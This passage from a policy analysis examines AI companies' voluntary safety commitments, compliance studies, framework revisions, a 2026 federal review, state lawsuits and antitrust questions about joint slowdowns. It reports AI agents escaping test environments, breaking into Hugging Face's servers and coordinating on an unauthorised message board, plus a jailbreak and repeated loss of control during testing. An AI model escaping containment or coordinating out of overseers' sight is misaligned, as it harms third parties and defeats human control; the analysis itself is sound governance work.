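A US state legislature can therefore enact Duties 1 to 3 and a properly limited Duty 4 without waiting for Congress. It should expect a lawsuit and accept that Congress may later replace its law. That is a reason to keep definitions and report formats close to those of California, New York and Illinois, so that developers can comply cheaply in the meantime and Congress has a tested model to copy.

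## Judging voluntary commitments by what companies did

Congress and the US states have the power to enact most of the sample statute. Whether they should depends partly on how well companies have kept their voluntary promises. The most useful evidence comes from promises that became hard to keep, since a company can easily keep a promise to do what it already planned to do.

### What companies promised, and to whom

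In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. The White House (2023) announced that September that eight more companies had signed, and Apple joined the following July, according to the White House (2024). The companies promised that, before release, employees and outsiders would attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming. They also promised to share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, reward people who report flaws, and publish what their models can and cannot do.

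At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East made a stronger promise to the British and South Korean governments. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, that said at what point a severe risk becomes intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risk below that point. Four more companies signed later.

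Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford noted from Paris that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Emirati company G42 had all released one by the time of the summit there.

President Trump added a voluntary federal review in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. Under the order, a developer may ask the government whether a model it is building is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. These tests would not cover biological weapons, the sample developer's main worry. An earlier draft allowed the government 90 days of early access instead of 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Trump had called off a signing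 event in May because he feared the draft would hold back American companies in the race with China.

The newest promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies agreed to strengthen their internal controls, hire an independent auditor to assess them, and set up a board committee to read the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to the text, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly drafted the accord. Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but did not sign, according to Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*.

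The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force in December. They then agreed to form an internal safety team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. According to The Jerusalem Post, the White House said only that companies "will aim" for a board committee to meet by the January date to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company that hired one by 31 December could therefore wait two years for a report without missing a deadline.

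### How well companies kept the 2023 commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check on those commitments. It divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. For example, it splits the promise to protect model weights into three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights.

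Two researchers separately scored each of the 16 companies on each indicator, which made 480 decisions. A company got a point if its own public documents, collected up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

| Company | Indicators met, out of 30 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83% |
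| Anthropic | 24 | 80% |
| Google | 23 | 77% |
| Microsoft | 22 | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 20 | 67% |
| IBM | 16 | 53% |
| Adobe, Nvidia, Salesforce | 15 | 50% |
| Cohere | 13 | 43% |
| Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 11 | 37% |
| Apple | 4 | 13% |

The average score was 53%. (The paper lists 37% for Adobe, but its averages are correct only if Adobe scored 50%.) Apple's score can't be fairly compared with the others because Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

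Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. Only Anthropic had publicly described a programme against insider threats. Companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and half scored zero. These scores are harder to excuse than those for model weights, because a reward scheme works only if people know about it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

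The highest average score, 92%, was for marking AI-made images and audio, but half the companies made no such products and most of the others already followed an industry standard. Every company also got a point for describing what its models can do, and these descriptions help sell the models. Companies seem to have done best where a promise required little extra effort or helped the business.

A zero in the study means that the researchers found no public evidence, and most of the commitments did not require companies to publish any. A company may guard its weights well and say nothing, since a detailed account of its defences could help a thief. The 17% therefore measures disclosure, and actual security could be much better. It could also be worse than a company's documents suggest, because the researchers did not inspect it themselves.

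The scoring was also generous in places. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Wang and colleagues gave such credit because the commitments were too vague to support a stricter standard. One commitment was to work on "advancing privacy", which almost any company could claim to do.

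The scores also don't measure whether the promises changed anyone's behaviour. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Both groups had more than 15 months to comply, so the researchers suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. Checking this would require knowing what each company was doing before July 2023.

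### Later scores

The Seoul commitments had one part that anyone could check, the deadline for publishing a framework. By late 2025, 12 of the 20 signers had published one. xAI released a draft in time for the Paris summit and promised a final version within three months. It missed that date and published the final version in August 2025.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling and colleagues graded all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost none of the frameworks put a number on the risk the company would accept or named an AI capability that would make it stop development, though the Seoul signers had promised to define something close to both. The grades depend on the criteria, and a young industry was likely to score poorly on standards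 drawn from nuclear power, but a company could have scored 52% just by copying the best existing practice on every criterion.

Companies have also become less open by at least one measure. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers and others publish, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that drop may come from changes to the indicators.

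A dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shows why it is hard to tell whether a company has kept a vague promise. Google made the model available to the public in March 2025 but did not publish a safety document until about three weeks later. Google said the first version was experimental. In August, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Whether it did depends partly on whether an experimental version that anyone can use counts as a release, and no official body was responsible for deciding that.

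### How companies rewrote their own frameworks

A company can usually change a framework it finds inconvenient. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, committed it to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In May 2025, about a week before releasing the first model to need its next level of security, the company narrowed that level's requirements, which no longer included stopping certain sophisticated insiders from stealing the model's weights.

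Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026, when it dropped the unconditional promise to pause. TIME reported in *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) that, under the new version, the company would delay development if its leaders thought both that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It would also publish regular risk reports and a list of safety goals. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors continued.

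OpenAI had made a similar argument in April 2025, when it added a clause to its framework saying it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. In the same revision, it removed persuasion from the dangers the framework tracks, saying it would handle it through its usage rules instead.

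After employees protested in 2018 against its work on a military drone project, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed that promise in February 2025, citing competition and a more complex geopolitical landscape. Wildeford says the change may have been justified, which would show the value of a flexible promise, but he also sees a pattern of companies making bold promises under public pressure and quietly withdrawing them later.

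Some revisions made frameworks stricter. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list of tracked dangers in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

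Companies need to be able to revise their policies, because a test from 2023 may be useless for a model built in 2026. But Anthropic and OpenAI both loosened the terms that would have put them at the greatest disadvantage if rivals did not adopt them too. A promise to stop protects the public mainly when stopping would hurt the company's business, and that is also when the company has the strongest reason to rewrite the promise.

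### The pauses of 2026

Companies have also accepted delays that no statute clearly required. In July 2026, OpenAI models in internal testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face. About six weeks later, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. It had also invited two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a court filing by a nonprofit that wants more disclosure from the government, they reconstructed the attack from about 1,300 transcripts and found that roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board, with some 700 taking part. Few companies in any industry let outsiders publish so much about a failure so soon.

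OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it said that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This is good evidence that a company under heavy competitive pressure can stop its most valuable work for eleven days and use the time to fix a problem.

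However, the pause came after a second containment failure, and the first had already damaged another company. OpenAI had the highest score in the 2025 compliance study. The study's indicators included red-teaming and security for model weights, but did not cover whether a company could keep its own agents inside a test environment.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The delay, which did not follow an incident, applies to the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and it will wait 14 days before using each new one for research on making models more capable.

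Nine months earlier, the company had removed the rule requiring it to pause in some circumstances. The delay shows that it was still willing to stop without the rule. But outsiders could not have known in advance that it would, and they cannot make it wait the full six weeks if it decides in January that four were enough.

### What one company's restraint can achieve

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models AI progress, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's ‘We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2’* (2026) that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days. This median estimate is about 5% to 7% of the length of the delay.

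The number comes from a model and could easily be several times too high or too low, but one would expect a small effect, because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue during the delay, as does all the work at OpenAI, Google and the Chinese laboratories. A delay by the leading developer matters more than one by a company in fourth place, because other companies can't yet build what the leader has decided not to.

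A short delay can still be worthwhile for other reasons. A thief cannot steal a model that does not exist yet, and six weeks may be enough to fix a weakness in a data centre's security. A company that delays also lowers the chance that its own model causes the next accident, and it gives legislators an example to cite when a rival claims that any delay would be ruinous.

But it cannot change the rivals' incentives. Wildeford describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting, although both would be better off if neither did. Suppose two developers have each finished a model that needs three more months of safety work. The table shows one developer's profit, using invented numbers, and the other faces the same choice.

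| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | $10 billion | $4 billion |
| Developer releases early | $12 billion | $6 billion |

Each developer earns $2 billion more by releasing early, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release early and earn $6 billion each, although they would earn $10 billion each if both waited. If one promises to wait, the other still has no reason to wait. A penalty of more than $2 billion for early release would make waiting the better choice whatever the rival does, but California's maximum fine of $1 million would not change the choice.

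Real companies are not quite in this position. They deal with each other repeatedly, they care about their reputations, and some of their leaders sincerely fear what they are building. A firm that sells to banks and hospitals may also lose more from an accident than it gains from a three-month lead. Companies could in theory agree to wait, but that raises antitrust problems, and chatbot subscribers have already sued over an alleged agreement to slow down. These reasons for restraint may be enough for an eleven-day pause. They are much less likely to hold for a year with a competitor close behind, and Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote exceptions for that case.

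### How voluntary the federal review is

Companies can ignore the review without breaking any rule in President Trump's June order. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine asked at the time whether the government might use early access to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions. The Commerce Department gave companies a reason to share that concern ten days after Trump signed the order.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter that barred it from giving any foreign national access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not screen out foreign nationals at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone. Protect Democracy alleges that the company had ninety minutes to comply. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter,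 according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

The government had apparently learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. It also wrote that government should be able to block unsafe models, but through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

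The directive's legal basis was untested. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department relied on a 2018 statute about emerging technologies and on a rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled export. It had also said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet, without handing over the code, is not an export. A bill to give the department power over remote access was still pending in Congress, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power. A customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the directive, but the department soon withdrew it, which probably left the court with little reason to rule.

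On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. He added that the department could bring the controls back if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments.

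In the same weeks, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal".

The order calls the review voluntary, but a request from an official who can shut down a developer's models is hard to refuse. Any developer that now considers skipping the review knows that the Commerce Department once shut down a rival's best models in an evening. This does not prove that the review is compulsory in practice. The department acted on a specific report about a jailbreak, and Anthropic had not refused to cooperate, since it had spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the government before launch. The review process also did not exist until August.

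The public cannot judge the matter because the administration has not published the review's rules. On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was complete but declined to describe it, although it is not classified. According to TechRadar, the administration argues that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret and that national security tests may contain classified information. That is a good reason to withhold the tests, but a weak reason to withhold the terms on which companies take part. Protect Democracy sued four federal offices on 1 September to obtain those terms, the participants' names, and the criteria for choosing trusted partners.

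Smaller developers have a practical complaint about the secrecy. Fortune (2026) found that companies that publish their weights were unsure whether they could submit a model, and that some feared customers would prefer "government-approved" closed models. Fortune also cited reports that a developer's own staff would have limited access to a model during the 30 days, which would be a heavier burden than the order's wording suggests.

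A licensing statute like Duty 4 would restrict developers more openly, but it could include the procedural protections that Anthropic lacked on 12 June. The episode should worry people who prefer voluntary arrangements because they distrust government power, since officials used a great deal of power without having to explain much.

The review may or may not become law. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) compares two earlier voluntary schemes. The government's 2014 cybersecurity framework became compulsory for federal agencies in 2017 because the White House controlled their budgets. President Obama's 2012 privacy principles were supposed to become a statute, but no one in Congress sponsored the draft bill. Liu thinks AI is closer to the cybersecurity case because the government buys so much of it. But the cybersecurity framework is still voluntary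 for most private companies, so even the successful example did not produce a general law.

### A checklist for judging a pledge

Five questions help to judge how much a pledge is worth, such as the sample developer's promise about its biological-weapons test.

- Is it specific? The developer should name the test, the failing score and the safeguards it would add. "Release" should cover experimental versions and use by its own staff.
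- Can someone measure whether the company kept it? "We will run this test before every release" has a yes-or-no answer, whereas "we will take biological risks seriously" does not.
- Do outsiders check? They need access to the test records, freedom to publish what they find, and a date by which they must report. An auditor whom the company can dismiss for bad news is a weak check.
- Is it hard to revise? A company could give 90 days' notice of any change and apply the old terms to models already in training. Then it could not lower the standard in the week before a launch.
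- Is it costly to break? The cost has to be large compared with what the company would gain, and it has to fall on the people who decide.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, sets a similar test for accountability, which requires that others be able to observe what a company did, make it justify itself before a competent body, and impose consequences. Rost compared six ways of governing AI and considered frontier laboratories' voluntary commitments the weakest in design.

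The main pledges do as follows on the five questions.

| | Specific | Measurable | Checked by outsiders | Hard to revise | Costly to break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Mostly not | Only after researchers wrote their own indicators | No official check | Companies could withdraw at any time | Reputation only |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | A clear deadline, but companies set their own risk limits | Publication is, risk limits rarely are | No official check | Companies can rewrite the frameworks behind them | Reputation only |
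| Companies' safety frameworks | Varies | Partly | Sometimes, by invitation | No | Mostly reputation, though California can now fine a large developer for not following its own |
| Federal review, 2026 | Terms unpublished | Tests are classified | The government does the checking | The president can revoke the order | No penalty in the order, but the government has other powers |
| White House accord, 2026 | Dates are, standards are not | Hiring an auditor is, the quality of the audit is not | Yes, by an auditor the company hires | No known restriction | Reputation, and pressure from the White House |

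The promises that Anthropic made to Lutnick in June carry a stronger penalty than any commitment in the table, because the Commerce Department could take the company's best models off the market again if Anthropic broke them. But they are hard for outsiders to check, since the two sides negotiated them in private.

The accord's deadlines will soon allow a better test. By early February 2027, anyone will be able to ask each of the six companies who its auditor is, what the auditor may see, when the first report is due and whether it will be public.

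## Enforcing a voluntary promise in court

Suppose one of the six companies that signed the White House accord never hires an auditor. The accord is not a law, so the government cannot fine the company for breaking it. But safety promises can give someone grounds to sue when companies use them to attract customers or investors, write them into contracts, or publish them because statutes such as California's SB 53 now require it.

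| Route | Who can sue | What they must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission Act | The FTC | A statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices |
| US state consumer protection laws | Attorneys general, and often customers | Much the same, though customers usually have to show a loss |
| Securities fraud | Investors and the federal securities regulator | The company knowingly or recklessly made a false statement that matters to investors; investors must also prove that they relied on it and that it caused their loss |
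| Contract | The other party, and sometimes people the parties meant to benefit | The company made a definite promise in exchange for something, and broke it |
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | A large developer did not follow its own framework, or made a materially false or misleading statement about it or about catastrophic risk |

### Vague aims and specific statements

Imagine that the sample developer has two statements on its website.

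- "We aim to put safety first in everything we build."
- "Since 1 June 2026, we have run our biological-weapons test on every model before releasing it."

In July the company releases a model without running the test. An attorney general who sued over the first statement would have to prove that the company did not aim at safety. The company's lawyers could point to its safety staff and its other tests, and argue that skipping one test was a reasonable decision. Judges also often treat statements like the first as puffery, vague praise that no sensible customer takes as fact. The second statement is false if the company has no test records for the July model.

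A dated statement about the past is also easier to enforce than a promise. If the developer had written in January that it "will" test every model, it might have been sincere then and changed its mind in July, so breaking the promise wouldn't necessarily make it a lie. The attorney general would have to show that the developer never intended to keep the promise, or that it left the promise on its website after deciding to ignore it.

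### Investors and contract partners

Investors have recovered large sums over safety claims. In 2010 an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Shareholders sued, alleging that Massey had misled them about its accident rates and its commitment to safety. After a judge let the case go ahead, the company that had bought Massey settled for $265 million. But in *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court rejected a suit over a health insurer's general statements about integrity and compliance, because no reasonable investor would rely on them.

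Investors can sue only if they lost money on their shares because of the false statement. If the sample developer skips its test and nothing goes wrong, investors have no case, even though the public ran the same risk. Congress also gives listed companies some protection from such suits over forecasts that come with proper warnings.

Contract law rarely helps someone who has only read a company's website. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Northwest Airlines gave passenger records to NASA, the US space agency, for a security study. Passengers argued that this broke the airline's published privacy policy. A federal judge dismissed their contract claim in 2004, partly because they did not say they had read the policy.

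A large customer can avoid this problem by writing the biological-weapons test into its purchase agreement. A government can also negotiate binding promises. California did this when OpenAI restructured in 2025, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). But if a model attacks a hospital's network, the hospital usually can't enforce someone else's contract.

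### Misleading customers

Deception law covers many promises that no statute required. Snapchat told users that their photos would disappear after a few seconds, but recipients could easily save them. No law required the company to make photos disappear, but the FTC still accused it of deception. Snapchat settled in 2014 and accepted 20 years of outside privacy monitoring. The FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone or that a customer lost money.

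It is difficult to show that a statement in a safety framework mattered to customers. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals has probably never read the developer's policy on biological weapons. The FTC presumes that a company's express claims about its product matter, but the company can try to prove otherwise. The FTC would have a stronger case if the developer had sent its framework to banks and hospitals to persuade them to buy its product.

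Companies sometimes reply that they were taking part in public debate rather than selling anything. Nike made this argument when it was sued over press releases and letters denying that its suppliers mistreated factory workers. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's highest court held, by four votes to three, that these statements were commercial speech, so a Californian could sue over them under consumer protection law. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but then dismissed the case without ruling on that question, and Nike settled.

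The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. It first obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company violates that order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 through this process. US states can often seek penalties immediately. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation in a case against OpenAI, according to PPC Land. If a court treated 10,000 misled subscribers as 10,000 violations, the maximum would be $100 million, compared with $1 million for one violation of SB 53.

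### The states' suits against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI. Its Attorney General brought the case under the state's deceptive practices act and common law, the rules judges have developed through earlier cases. Sam Altman is also a defendant.

On 12 June a coalition of attorneys general opened its own investigation. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on advertising, user engagement, health data, minors, older people and sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear). OpenAI said it would engage constructively, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026).

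On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate, coordinated suits in their own courts. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, all eight allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing and failing to warn customers properly. Arizona's five counts cover most of the legal theories in these suits.

- OpenAI made false statements about safety, suitability for teenagers, human oversight and its app store ratings.
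- It hid design choices, such as making ChatGPT seem human and flattering, that encourage users to depend on it.
- It unfairly offered a dangerous and addictive product without adequate testing or age checks.
- It unfairly offered unlicensed and often inaccurate medical, legal and accounting advice.
- It deceived customers by failing to secure its test environments and hiding the hacking incidents that followed.

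Some states added other claims. Arkansas alleges negligence, public nuisance, defective design and violations of its children's privacy law. Montana accuses OpenAI of collecting minors' data without consent.

The states want civil penalties, damages, deletion of data and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want courts to restrict the development of self-improving models until OpenAI shows that the models' aims fit human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Such an order would impose something close to Duty 4 on one company, with a judge instead of a licensing agency.

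OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company wanted policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company" (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). This is a fair objection to the remedy, since an order against OpenAI would not bind its rivals, but it is no defence if OpenAI misled its customers. In early December the cases were seven weeks old, and the states had yet to prove their allegations at trial.

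Similar suits have succeeded before. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement and new child safety measures after nearly every US state brought claims against it. The FTC also reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents on the day the eight states sued. Each demand was more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards and marketing.

California's November suit concerns frontier safety more directly. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. He says the company actually broke its own internal policies and missed signs that its agents had escaped before they attacked Hugging Face. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents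 more than 80 times during testing.

OpenAI replied that Bonta "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Bonta will have a good deception case if he can match a specific claim about monitoring to a gap in the company's records. A general assurance that OpenAI takes safety seriously would help him much less.

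Deception law is seriously limited as a safety tool because a company can comply by telling the truth. If a developer disclosed that it tests dangerous models without most of their safeguards, customers could no longer say it had misled them, but the tests would be just as dangerous. California's nuisance claim and the states' unfairness claims partly avoid this problem because they concern what OpenAI did as well as what it said.

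### How SB 53 makes a framework binding

SB 53 avoids many of these difficulties by making the framework a source of legal duties. The statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. It also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow it. The attorney general does not have to find a customer who read the framework or lost money because of it. If a company promises in its framework to run a biological-weapons test before every release and then skips one, the attorney general can sue for breach of the framework even if the company never lied about it.

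*Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as published by Public.Law, penalizes both false statements and failures to follow the framework. A company is not liable for a false statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators added that exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million while the bill was pending.

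The first public accusation under the law came in February 2026, about a month after it took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Altman said was the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity risk category in the company's framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

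OpenAI answered that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods. Its tests suggested that the model could not, although the company admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company also called its framework's wording "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said he did not find the wording ambiguous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

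A company's lawyers might conclude from this dispute that promising less is safer. If the sample developer's next framework says "We will run our biological-weapons test on every model, including versions that only our staff use", each missed test could cost it up to $1 million. An attorney general could hardly ever prove a violation if the framework instead says "We expect to run appropriate tests where relevant". The law firm ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) advised developers' legal teams to assess which parts of their protocols and test results they could safely withhold.

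SB 53 limits this incentive somewhat by requiring the framework to address ten topics. Customers may also prefer a developer that makes firm promises, and a $1 million fine is small enough that a large company might risk it. But the law sets no minimum danger level or test. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, described its requirements as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice". Raising the fine without adding a minimum standard could make the problem worse by giving companies even more reason to write frameworks that they could not break.

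A developer may also rewrite an inconvenient promise without advance notice, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change. Attorneys general could still use deception law if the developer left the old promise on its website in the meantime.

SB 53 does not cover every serious failure either. The Hugging Face attack fell outside its disclosure and enforcement rules, according to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI itself disclosed the attack and now supports a stricter law. This gap in SB 53 may be why the title page of Bonta's complaint cites only the state's older unfair competition and nuisance statutes.

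### When competitors promise together

Developers could escape the prisoner's dilemma by agreeing to slow down together, but then their customers might sue.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A plaintiff has to prove an agreement, because companies may make the same decision independently. If competitors share information about a security flaw, a court would normally weigh the benefits against any harm to competition. An agreement to delay better products is riskier because it looks like an agreement to limit supply.

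An agreement between companies not to compete may be illegal even if they meant well. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had forbidden its members to compete on price. It argued that low-priced engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that defence because companies cannot justify an agreement not to compete by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay their introduction. The carmakers settled without admitting the accusation.

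On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers nationwide. The case centres on the events of 12 September, when Dario Amodei published an essay urging companies to slow AI development together, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers say this was an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable. They also point to a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

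The subscribers object to rivals agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company slowing down on its own. The weakest part of their case is that endorsing an essay is not the same as agreeing to do what it proposes. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, and public statements about what the industry should do might not meet that standard. A signed promise by all four companies to delay their next models by three months would be much stronger evidence.

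Such a case could be expensive. Suppose 10 million subscribers pay $20 a month and an illegal three-month delay makes the service worth 10% less to them. They lose $60 million, and antitrust law triples the damages to $180 million. In the earlier example of two rival developers, each earned $4 billion more if both waited than if both released early. A subscriber's lawyer would cite that extra profit as the developers' real reason for agreeing to wait.

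### The debate over a waiver

Amodei had anticipated this problem. He asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that laboratories could discuss safety, and wrote that officials could mediate the talks "or at least enable" them. Altman said safety work need not wait for a waiver. Both positions are reasonable, because a company can improve its own testing without a waiver, but agreeing with a rival on a release date could violate antitrust law.

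In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators had tried to add an antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, by October the administration was calling the request "moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies wanted to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, also called the request a ruse and proposed a way to hold safety talks without an exemption.

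In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether a joint slowdown for safety should count as ordinary cooperation or needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

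A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. This would probably be enough for sharing test methods or warnings about escaped agents. But the letter does not stop customers from suing, so it would give companies little protection if they agreed to delay their products. Congress could stop such suits with an antitrust exemption, though it would then have to prevent companies from using safety talks to divide up the market.

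### Why a statute avoids most of the problem

If Congress required every large developer to wait for a licence, the developers would not need to agree with one another to wait. Congress can require conduct that its antitrust statutes would otherwise forbid.

US states and cities have similar freedom. In *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), landlords argued that rent control in Berkeley, California, was illegal price-fixing. The Supreme Court disagreed because the city had imposed the limit itself, and landlords who obeyed it had not agreed with one another to fix rents. The same reasoning would protect developers that all ran a safety test because Illinois required it.

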